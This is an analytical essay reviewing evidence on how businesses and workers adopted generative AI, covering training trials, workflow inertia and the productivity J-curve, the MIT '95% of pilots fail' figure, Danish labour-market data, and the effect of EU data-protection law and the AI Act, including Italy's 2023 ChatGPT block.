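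The need for retraining was *bypassed* as a barrier to *starting* to use AI. Many workers say they need training, and a little of it raises use, but very large numbers of people started without it.

### Does training make people use AI well?

In Chen and Bao's study, trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher, or about a third of a letter grade, than students who had access to AI but no training. About three-quarters of the untrained students with access never used the model, so it is less surprising that they did no better than students without AI. They also wrote shorter answers.

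Chen and Bao estimate, with large margins of error, that training helped mainly by getting more students to use the model, not by making existing users more skilled. But if the whole gain had come from the extra 15% of students who used the model, each would have had to gain 1.8 grade points (0.27 ÷ 0.15), or nearly two letter grades. Either training also helped students who would have used the model anyway, or chance inflated the result, which is a risk when the extra users number only about eight in a group of around 55.

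*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a second randomised trial, which found a bigger effect, but on learning. In the trial, 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering from lecture slides alone, with an AI assistant, or with an assistant and a structured method for writing prompts. On a later test without AI, students taught the method scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those with slides alone, enough to lift an average student to about the 80th percentile. Students who used the assistant without guidance scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than the slides-only group. The test did not measure how well students could do a job with AI.

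Training can also fail. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Pairs in one group had to discuss a plan on a video call and then ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript. They produced fewer and worse documents than pairs who worked as they liked. Many did not follow the method. Of the 165 people whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 77 failed to meet their partner online and only 37 used Copilot together as intended.

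The same group then learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", while the other group received ordinary training in Copilot's features. The best documents from the thought-partner group were better than the best from the other group, but there was little sign of general improvement. One group attended in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so the effects of training and time of day can't be fully separated. Farach and colleagues work for Microsoft, which if anything makes the disappointing result for the structured method more credible.

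People can gain a good deal without special training. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) randomly assigned 1,174 adults to solve a business problem with or without an AI assistant, with pay depending on the result. The assistant improved performance at every level of education, and people with less education gained the most. Education still affected how effectively people used the assistant and how well they did on later work without it.

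This can be true even though educated people use AI more in the surveys. In Korea, for example, graduates of four-year colleges were 13 percentage points more likely to use it than people with only a high school education, even after Suh and Oh allowed for occupation, income and other differences. Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, explains that controlled studies remove differences in adoption by giving everyone the tool. They show how much people with less skill could gain from AI, while the surveys show who chooses to use it.

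Practice with AI probably matters as well, though the evidence is weaker. About 36% of recent users in the Korean survey said their output had fallen, and 40% of that group, or roughly one recent user in seven, said they weren't used to the technology. Someone whose output fell for another reason might give the same explanation. More experience in the job, by contrast, went with smaller time savings, about one percentage point less of working time for workers with ten more years in their occupation.

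Some advocates of training claim more than these results support. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes an official course that taught civil servants in Brazil's Federal District to set up free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for their own work. It reports productivity gains in two cases and argues that the course's official status gives these results extra validity. That status can't replace a comparison with similar offices that didn't take the course. Training also can't remove some obstacles. *Multi-Level Barriers to Generative AI Adoption Across Disciplines and Professional Roles* (Yang, Öge and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 staff at a British university. Academics outside science and technology mainly raised ethical and cultural objections, while administrative staff more often pointed to rules and infrastructure.

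The retraining claim held up for using AI well, but in a much weaker form than forecasters gave it. Skill still limits what people get from language models, and trained users did better than untrained ones in the two student trials. Nothing in this evidence suggests that most workers need months of instruction. There is little randomised evidence from ordinary workplaces, or on whether the benefit of training lasts once everyone has had some practice. *Using Generative AI Well* (2026), a trial that gives Swiss pupils AI training before they apply for apprenticeships, will run until the end of 2028.

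### Who builds the systems?

The shortage of specialists mattered most when each adopter had to build its own model, which few now do. A few providers compete for the researchers whom Tencent and Element AI counted, and the providers' customers don't have to.

Firms that want to connect a language model to their own records still need technical staff, but existing employees seem to do some of this work. Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish workers to describe any new tasks that chatbots had created for them. Fitting the tools into the workplace was the largest category, at about 26% of the AI-related tasks, and its share was highest in IT support and software development. Developers described giving coding assistants feedback and examples from their own projects, while lawyers described writing rules for the use of AI, which takes no programming.

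The verdict on specialists for *building systems* is *shifted*. Providers now need the people who can train models, while their customers need software engineers and staff who know the firm's data for the later stage of integration. Large firms are ahead in integration, which is consistent with a shortage of engineers but may also reflect their bigger budgets.

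## Did established ways of working slow firms down?

Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's survey of late 2025 and early 2026, 64% of AI-using firms said they had made no changes to their business in order to use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued in 2017 that the large gains from AI would come only after firms reorganised. So far, nine in ten executives report no gain in productivity. That fits the argument, but it would also fit if AI were not much use to firms. To tell which explanation is right, we need to compare firms that have reorganised with firms that have not.

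### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explained how a new general-purpose technology can make total factor productivity (output divided by all the labour and capital used to produce it) look worse before it looks better. When a firm builds a machine for its own use, statisticians count the machine as output, and in later years as an input. When the firm instead pays its staff to redesign procedures or retrain, statisticians usually count the wages as a cost and record no output.

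Suppose a firm uses $10 million of labour and capital a year and sells $10 million of goods. For two years it puts a tenth of its staff and equipment on redesigning its procedures, so it sells only $9 million a year. Then everyone returns to ordinary work, and under the new procedures the firm sells $10.5 million a year. The redesign cost $2 million in total. Suppose using it is worth $300,000 a year, roughly what the firm might pay to rent a $2 million machine.

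| Period | Counted inputs | Goods sold | Redesign work done | Use of the finished redesign | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10m | $10m | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each year of the redesign | $10m | $9m | $1m | – | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Each year afterwards | $10m | $10.5m | – | $0.3m | 1.05 | 1.02 |

Measured productivity is goods sold divided by counted inputs. True productivity also counts the redesign work as output while it is under way, and the use of the finished redesign as an input afterwards. The official figures would therefore show a 10% fall that never happened, followed by a 5% gain when the true gain was about 2% (10.5 ÷ 10.3 ≈ 1.02). On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, like a J. The error fades once firms' spending on redesign becomes steady.

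Brynjolfsson and his two colleagues used share prices to estimate the size of this hidden investment. If a firm buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by $3 million, they infer that investors are also valuing the training and new procedures that came with the computers. They estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level because of uncounted investment related to computer hardware and software. They found that the effects of AI at that time were "small but growing". The estimate depends on investors valuing firms correctly, which is a doubtful assumption for technology shares.

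The dip can also be a real loss. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found, using data on US manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, that those using AI in production first became less productive and later more so. Uncounted investment could not explain all of the dip, because the researchers saw disruption inside the factories, where adopters built up larger stocks of half-finished goods, bought robots and shed workers. Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average, but a firm starting out should expect a smaller gain because it may not get through them. McElheran concluded in an MIT Sloan article that "AI isn't plug-and-play". However, the AI in these factories was mostly an older kind that firms had to fit into their production lines, and a chatbot may not cause a comparable dip.

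### How much firms have changed

Among AI-using firms surveyed by the Census Bureau, 64% said they had changed nothing, 15% had trained existing staff, 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. In 65% of firms whose workers used AI, the workers used it for three or fewer tasks.

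Most of these tasks were ordinary office work. Among firms using generative AI, 85% used it to write or edit documents and emails, and half used it to search for information. Tabarrok adds that 44% of firms using AI said it had enhanced work an employee already did, 10% said it had performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it had introduced a new task. Among firms where AI had taken over tasks, the share reporting that it had taken over "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. But these firms were a tenth of adopters, and adopters were only about a fifth of all firms.

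Executives don't use AI much either. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, more than two-thirds of executives used AI in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours.

A firm can evidently start using AI without reorganising, since most adopters did so. As a barrier to *use*, workflow inertia was *bypassed*.

Records from OpenAI suggest that use is getting deeper, at least among its larger customers. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that organisations buy and manage centrally. All five researchers worked for OpenAI or were paid by it. The amount of text that ChatGPT produced for these customers rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose nearly fourfold among organisations that had joined by June 2025, so they accounted for about half the growth. Some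 of the increase may come from newer models, which tend to write more for each request.

The timing of this growth fits the inertia argument poorly. Use sped up in early 2026 for all the firms at once, regardless of when they had joined. If firms mostly needed time to learn how to use AI, each firm's use should have sped up a certain number of months after it joined. Better models or new features are a more likely cause than reorganisation, which is unlikely to have happened in every firm in the same quarter.

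Use was also scattered across each organisation. Six months after the average customer joined, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of its weekly users and executives about 9%. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. More than half of users wrote documentation or other technical text with ChatGPT, and large minorities used it for research, planning, legal questions or data analysis. Many individuals seem to have found their own uses for the tool, and Chatterji and colleagues think its long-run value will depend on whether firms make this scattered use more organised.

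### Which firms and workers go further

If AI depends on complementary investment, it should be easier to adopt for firms that had already invested in their organisation. Chatterji and colleagues found that US public companies with more accumulated spending on selling and administration per employee by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise later. Economists use this spending as a rough measure of investment in organisation, though it also pays for things like advertising. When the researchers left out technology companies and other research-heavy sectors, the estimated link halved and they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

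Schubert's (2026) study of remote work, *Organizational Technology Ladders*, gives better evidence of cause. During the pandemic, US firms came under pressure to offer remote work when employers competing for the same workers offered it. Schubert compared firms that faced different amounts of this pressure, which had little to do with AI. Schubert estimates that in firms with ten percentage points more remote hiring in 2021–2022, the share of job advertisements mentioning generative AI was 0.4 points higher in 2023–2024. Between occupations in the same firm, the difference was 0.7 points. Remote work had pushed firms to improve their data systems and hire more technical and managerial staff, which apparently made generative AI easier to adopt. However, job advertisements only show a firm's official plans and miss employees who use a chatbot on their own.

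Workers' control over their jobs seems to matter too. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, of whom 12% used generative AI for their job. People in occupations well suited to AI were more likely to use it, and this link was stronger where employees had a say in workplace decisions. Workplace size did not affect the link. Workers who are allowed to change how they do their jobs can try a tool on a real task and keep it if it helps, without waiting for a manager to rewrite a procedure. But employers that consult their staff may also differ in other ways, such as hiring people who like new tools.

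Henseke detected no effect of AI on the tasks in people's jobs. But most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, and the survey asked about changes due to new technology in general, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

### Why time saved on a task can disappear

Experienced employees know things that nobody has written down, such as which client hates surprises or what the boss means by a short memo, and a language model can't use this knowledge unless someone supplies it. For *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals in the United States and Canada about this problem, including a physician, an accountant, a pharmacist and an animator. Some pasted in pages of notes before making a request, explained who would read the result, or kept a separate conversation for each project. A project manager gave ChatGPT the typed-up sticky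 notes from an event and got a usable outline, but then had to make it more specific to the event.

AI companies have tried to give models more context by letting them take in more documents. Moss and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Models tend to miss information in the middle of a very long input, and much of what users mean by context comes from dealings between people and was never in a document. Some participants also withheld information for privacy reasons. The researchers chose people who used AI often, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the participants' frustrations. But 15 interviews can't show how common these problems are.

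Users also have to check what AI gives them. For a newsletter, one research analyst asked for an eight-sentence summary of each story, then cut it to the two or three sentences needed. A radiologist stuck on an unusual scan took a chatbot's suggestions as a starting point and looked them up in a reference work. Others used AI only for tasks where a "good enough" answer would do, such as brainstorming. That leaves them less to check, but it also means they don't use AI for the work where mistakes matter most.

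Checking AI output can become a separate task. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had created entirely new tasks for about 8% of users whose employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, and for about 17% of users whose employers had promoted them. These tasks included reviewing the quality of AI output and making sure it complied with the rules.

Saving time on one step doesn't increase output if the next step can't keep up. For example, five analysts at an insurer might together write 20 reports a week, which is as many as the one manager who approves them can read. If a language model lets the analysts write 40, the insurer still sends out only 20, and the rest wait for approval. To benefit, the insurer has to let some reports go out without approval, train another approver, or move analysts to other work. The same kind of bottleneck may explain why half-finished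 goods piled up in American factories after they adopted AI.

The insurer's managers might not want to drop the approval step, because it settles who is responsible. If a report drafted by AI contains a serious mistake, the blame could fall on the analyst, the manager who signed it or the department that bought the software. Until someone decides who is responsible, everyone is safest checking everything. The checking may not improve the results. A newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish describes a meta-analysis in which a person made the final decision in over 95% of the human-AI combinations studied. Adding the person made performance worse whenever the AI alone outperformed the person.

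### Why software development moved faster

In 2024, nearly half of American workers in computer and mathematical occupations used generative AI, compared with one in eight in personal services, according to figures that Henseke cites. A preprint covering tens of thousands of engineers, which TinyFish summarises, estimates that those who adopted AI completed about 24% more code changes. The preprint cautions that completed changes don't measure value to customers, since a programmer can split one change into three. The effect may already be visible in national statistics. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per hour in that sector has risen unusually quickly since generative AI appeared, well ahead of the economy as a whole. The sector also includes publishing, film and telecoms, so the rise can't all be attributed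 to software firms.

When a programmer wants to change how a website calculates delivery charges, a language model can read much of the context it needs, because the existing code and the record of earlier changes and the reasons for them are already text. After the model writes the change, the programmer runs automated tests, which show within minutes whether the change has broken anything they cover. Usually one colleague reviews it. If customers later report a fault, the team can restore the previous version.

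A manager who asks for a new clause in a supply contract cannot test it beforehand. A fault may emerge only three years later, in a dispute, when it is too late to restore the old clause. Several people may have to approve the change, and the only person who knows the reasons for the existing wording may have retired.

Software teams had adopted automated tests, shared code archives and quick reviews long before language models. They had therefore already made much of the complementary investment, which weakens their speed in adopting AI as a counterexample to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. But language models are unusually good at code, partly because AI developers can use the same automated tests to train them, and programmers tend to like new tools. Better models would have spread quickly among programmers even if software teams had been no better organised than anyone else.

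The argument that established ways of working limit how deeply firms use AI held up. Most adopters use AI for a few tasks without changing their procedures, and the more thorough users tend to be firms and occupations that had already reorganised for other reasons. The simultaneous jump in ChatGPT use in early 2026 indicates that other factors also limit depth.

### Do 95% of company AI pilots fail?

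*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reported that "95% of organizations are getting zero return", and people who think businesses are getting nothing from AI often quote this figure. The paper presents preliminary findings from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers reviewed over 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences between January and June 2025.

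Their data show something else:

| Share of organisations | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Successes as a share of pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Task-specific AI tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The famous figure is 100% minus the 5% in the bottom row. It therefore counts as failures the organisations that never ran a pilot, including the 40% that never looked at such a tool. Of those that did run a pilot, a quarter succeeded. (The last column is calculated from the rounded shares. Challapally and colleagues give about 83% for chatbots.)

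The study counted a task-specific tool as successful if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved each employee ten minutes a day might well not qualify, but its return wouldn't be zero. The study lasted six months, while large companies needed nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use, so some projects counted as failures were probably still under way. The sample is also very small, and if the 5% refers to the organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. Challapally and colleagues call the figures only "directionally accurate", because they come from interviews rather than company accounts.

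The claim became less precise as it spread. Fortune (2025) reported that about 5% of pilots achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", a narrower test than the study used. Fortune also described a different sample, with 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

The contrast between the table's two rows is more interesting than the 95%. One corporate lawyer's firm had paid $50,000 for a contract analysis tool, but the lawyer kept using ChatGPT for drafts because it was more flexible. The lawyer would not use ChatGPT for sensitive contracts, because it didn't remember clients' preferences or learn from earlier corrections. Challapally and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is software that doesn't learn. Yet when they asked people at these organisations how often various obstacles came up, unwillingness to adopt new tools scored highest, which is closer to plain inertia.

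### Pay, jobs and output

The Danish surveys allow the closest look at whether any of this has affected workers' pay or hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reported that workers saved an average of 3% of their time, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. In official records from before and after chatbots arrived, users' earnings and hours did not change relative to those of similar non-users. The March 2026 revision, with records up to December 2024, ruled out average effects larger than 2%.

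Working hours did not fall, because 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. The two researchers also found no change in pay or hours among people who used chatbots every day. Users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. But people often change occupation because they have found a better-paid job, so chatbots may explain little of the faster growth.

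Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use neither grew nor shrank relative to others, even when they also bought a company chatbot and trained their staff. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it had in the United States, but it fell no faster in workplaces that had adopted chatbots, so employers' use of AI probably didn't cause the decline.

These results are evidence against the expectation that firms with complementary investments would pull ahead quickly. They are weaker evidence against the J-curve, which allows for years of investment without visible gains, and Humlum and Vestergaard read their findings as consistent with the bottom of the curve. Output gains that a firm keeps as profit may also not show up in pay or hours, and the researchers couldn't check for them because their financial records for firms ended in 2022.

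Executives also report little effect from AI. In the four countries that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, more than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee. Some of these firms may have gained a little, since a manager would struggle to distinguish a 1% gain from other changes in sales. In the Census Bureau's survey, 2.0% of firms said AI had reduced their total employment in the past six months, 2.3% said AI had increased it, and the rest reported no change. The answers two years earlier were almost the same.

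The executives expect the next three years to be different. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.75 percentage points a year. That is half the gap between US productivity growth in the strong years of 1995–2004 and the weak years of 2005–2016. Such a delay would fit the J-curve, but managers who have just bought a technology tend to be optimistic about it.

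The most direct test is whether firms that integrate AI more thoroughly do better. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that they do, whether integration is measured by the number of business functions, the number of tasks or investment in operations. Job cuts were also associated with broad use across functions and with investment in operations, but not with workers' own use of AI once the researchers accounted for those two factors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would have predicted this pattern, since the larger effects appear where the firm itself has changed. But successful firms have more money and better managers, and may integrate AI more thoroughly for that reason.

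Evidence from older AI is just as hard to interpret. TechInformed describes a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' reasons for using AI in 2016–2018 with their industries' later performance. Productivity grew faster in industries where adopters had been keener to expand their range of goods or services. Other motives, such as automating tasks, had no clear connection with later performance, and the paper cautions that its data are limited.

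### Productivity and agents in late 2026

US labour productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The yearly figure is well above the 1.3% average of 2005–2016 that puzzled economists in 2017, but below the 2.8% of 1995–2004. A single quarter's figure means very little because quarterly growth varies widely and the Bureau often revises its estimates.

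AI may have contributed to the rise in productivity growth, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. According to Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, so the rise began before most firms used language models. Workers used generative AI in about 5% of their hours in August 2026. If they got 20% more done in those hours, output per hour across the economy would be 1% higher (0.05 × 0.20). That would add about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, while growth has risen by 0.8 points compared with 2005–2016.

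This calculation leaves out agents, which can work while the employee does something else. Agents could also get around established ways of working, because one that can operate a firm's existing software might take over a whole task without anyone redesigning it. In the ChatGPT Enterprise records, which end in March 2026, ordinary chatbot use still produced nearly all the text, and OpenAI's coding agent produced very little. TinyFish cites a study of 306 practitioners in which 68% of the agents in regular use ran for ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in, and the practitioners named reliability as their main difficulty. Firms using such agents still have to decide who steps in and what that person must check.

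The verdict on *economic effect* is *undecided*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues were right that the gains would be late, and firms that integrate AI more thoroughly perform better. But good management could explain the difference. The Danish workplaces that invested in chatbots had not changed pay or employment by the end of 2024. And a tool that most people use for an hour or two a week would have small effects even in a perfectly organised firm.

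## Did regulation slow general-purpose AI products?

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in the United States and the European Union in November 2022 without asking any regulator for permission. An Italian regulator later shut it out of the country for four weeks, and several rival products reached the EU months after the US. These delays affected particular products more than people's use of AI. It is harder to tell whether the law slows businesses, because a firm's lawyers can hold up a project without anyone outside the firm noticing.

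### What forecasters expected of the law

McKinsey had listed regulatory and social acceptance among the factors that could slow automation. The most specific forecasts concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which took effect on 25 May 2018. That day, Meyer (2018) wrote in *AI Has a Big Privacy Problem* that AI was "about to hit a major blockage".

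Two months earlier, Wallace and Castro (2018) had set out the argument in detail in *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. They expected eight of the nine provisions they examined to do mainly harm. The exception was a right to take one's data to another company, which might help competition. They argued that limits on reusing data collected for another purpose would make it harder to try out new uses of AI, and that fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is greater, would frighten small firms most.

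Two predictions about the GDPR can be checked. One was that it would discourage many foreign companies from offering AI services in the EU, and the other was that European firms would fall behind those in North America and Asia. Chivot and Castro (2019), in *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR To Remain Competitive*, repeated the warning a year after the law took effect.

The GDPR's right to human review of automated decisions, which Wallace and Castro considered the most direct restriction on AI, has mattered little to chatbots. If a bank lets software refuse loans, a customer can have the decision reviewed by a person with the authority to change it, which uses up some of the labour the software saved. But the right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. It doesn't apply when an employee asks a language model to draft a letter, reads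 it and sends it.

### Why chatbots needed no permission

Most rules that could hold back AI apply to a particular use or profession. A company selling software to diagnose disease may need to have it approved as a medical device, and many countries restrict who may practise law. A chatbot has no fixed use, because customers decide after buying a subscription whether to have it write a wedding speech or rank job applicants.

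The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one before they passed the Act in 2024, but much of the Act still depends on how a system is used. An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can take on the legal duties of a company that makes recruitment software, and may not know the rule exists.

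Data protection law is broader and covers almost any handling of personal data, including the collection of web pages to train a model. But it has no licensing stage. A company decides for itself that its actions are lawful and launches its product, and a regulator may investigate afterwards.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did so on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at OpenAI. It ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data for the time being. The European Audiovisual Observatory lists four grounds:

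- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- Nothing checked users' ages.

The second ground threatened the industry most, because every developer of language models had trained on text from the web. In its statement, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, the Garante referred to the "massive collection and processing of personal data".

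OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and asked for a meeting on 3 April. Eight days later the Garante set its terms in *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven conditions by the end of April. These included a notice explaining how it used personal data, a way for people to object to that use, and a way for them to have false statements about themselves corrected or, failing that, their data erased. OpenAI could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It had to rely on their consent or its own "legitimate interest", and the Garante reserved the right to check that choice later, according to its press release *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had more time to meet two further conditions, a plan for age checks and a publicity campaign.

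ChatGPT became available again in Italy on 28 April, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023). Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) describes a new information page and a welcome screen for returning Italian users. Users also had to state their age. OpenAI had changed its notices, forms and sign-up process, but the regulator's conditions did not require it to retrain the model.

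The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction. OpenAI had gained a recognised base in Ireland during the investigation, so the case belonged to the Irish regulator, which may still decide whether the training was lawful. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine and "zero survivors", but omits the €5 million that the Garante fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, in 2025. Even counting that fine, regulators have done very little to enforce the GDPR against AI, though forecasters expected the law to block it.

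### What programmers did during the block

The block came suddenly and only in Italy, so researchers could compare Italians with people in nearby countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured how activity in Italy changed from the four working days before the block to the first four working days of it, then subtracted the change in Austria, France and Spain over the same period.

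Overall, Italian programmers produced about as much as before, except that they closed fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs or requests for changes. The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of about 1.4%. Less experienced users, meaning those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something during the first two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners may lose time on faulty code from ChatGPT that they can't easily correct, or that the chatbot may distract them.

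*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, reported that programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release finished software in the first two working days. Three other measures of activity showed no clear change. The 2024 paper replaces this version and covers over four times as many users with different measures of output, so the 50% figure shouldn't be used.

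*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) conflicts with the newer result. It tracks 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. It estimates that losing ChatGPT cut programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Beginners in the sample lost the most output.

Four days may well be too short to see an effect on software projects that last for months. But over a longer period, anything else that happened in Italy and not in France or Portugal could be mistaken for the effect of the block. The 6.4% is also an average over all users, many of whom can't have been relying on a chatbot that was four months old. If a quarter of users were, each of those would have lost about a quarter of their output (6.4 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 26%). That is hard to believe when other tools were available, including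 GitHub's own coding assistant, Copilot, which worked in Italy throughout.

Many Italians also looked for a way round the block, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected from other EU countries. The effect faded over the next three days. People may search for a VPN without using one, but use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-detect entry points to a network that hides where users are, also rose by about a tenth that week.

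Businesses were less able to use this route, so a block that an individual can avoid in ten minutes may still stop a company completely. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices, so people probably used them mostly on private devices at home.

### Products that reached Europe late

Regulators elsewhere in the EU did not follow Italy's example, but several companies held products back:

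| Product | Opened in the US | Opened in the EU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | November 2022 | None |
| Google's Bard (now Gemini) | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |

Wallace and Castro were therefore right that foreign companies would hesitate, though the delays lasted months and all five products eventually launched in Europe. Data protection rules contributed to at least two of the delays. Ireland's regulator said in June 2023 that Google had not yet given it the information it needed about Bard, and a year later it asked Meta to postpone training on Europeans' posts. Apple instead blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to open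 their products to competitors.

Some of the delay had nothing to do with the EU. Meta AI did not reach any country outside the US until April 2024, so European law could have caused at most 11 months of its delay in the EU. Anthropic was a small company and may simply have started with English-speaking countries. Bard and Claude both opened in Britain on the same day as in the US, although Britain had kept the GDPR almost word for word after leaving the EU. The text of the law can't have been decisive in those two cases, though the way regulators enforced it might have been.

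Claude and Bard launched late in Europe, which gave Europeans less choice of language models. They could still use ChatGPT, except in Italy in April 2023.

### Do Europeans use AI less?

Europeans use generative AI less than Americans do, but the gap is hard to attribute to law. Eurostat found that 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used generative AI in the three months before its 2025 survey. In the US, 46% of adults aged 18 to 64 used it outside work in the second quarter of that year. The European figure includes more retired people, which lowers it.

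Differences within the EU are larger than this. Eurostat's figure was 48% in Denmark and 18% in Romania. Among firms with at least ten workers, 42% used AI in Denmark and 5% in Romania, with an EU average of 20%. National regulators may enforce the GDPR differently, but the law is the same in both countries, so something else must explain most of the gap. The EU average for firms is not clearly lower than the American one. The Census Bureau found 18% at the end of 2025, although it also counts firms with fewer than ten workers, which tend to use AI less.

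Surveys of workers point to causes other than regulation. Henseke found that people in jobs suited to AI were more likely to use it in countries where more workers regularly used computers and received training. Henseke also cites a 2026 study by Bick and colleagues, which found that differences in the workforce, the mix of firms and how much employers encouraged AI use accounted for most of the gap in use between the US and Europe.

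The finding by Bick and colleagues doesn't rule out an indirect effect of law, because employer encouragement might itself depend on the law. For example, a German manager might want staff to use a chatbot but say nothing because the company's lawyers haven't approved it. A statistical comparison would count this as a lack of encouragement, not as an effect of regulation.

### The AI Act and its deferral

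The AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The EU postponed some of the most demanding ones through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many duties for high-risk systems were due to apply.

| Date | What begins to apply |
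|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for companies that provide general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those companies |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that create intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit |
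| 2 August 2028 (was 2 August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as machinery and toys |

According to Danish Standards' *Digital omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was that the EU wanted technical standards and guidelines on how to comply to be ready before companies' duties began. Legislators were not simply loosening the rules, since they also added the new December ban described in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a general pause, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

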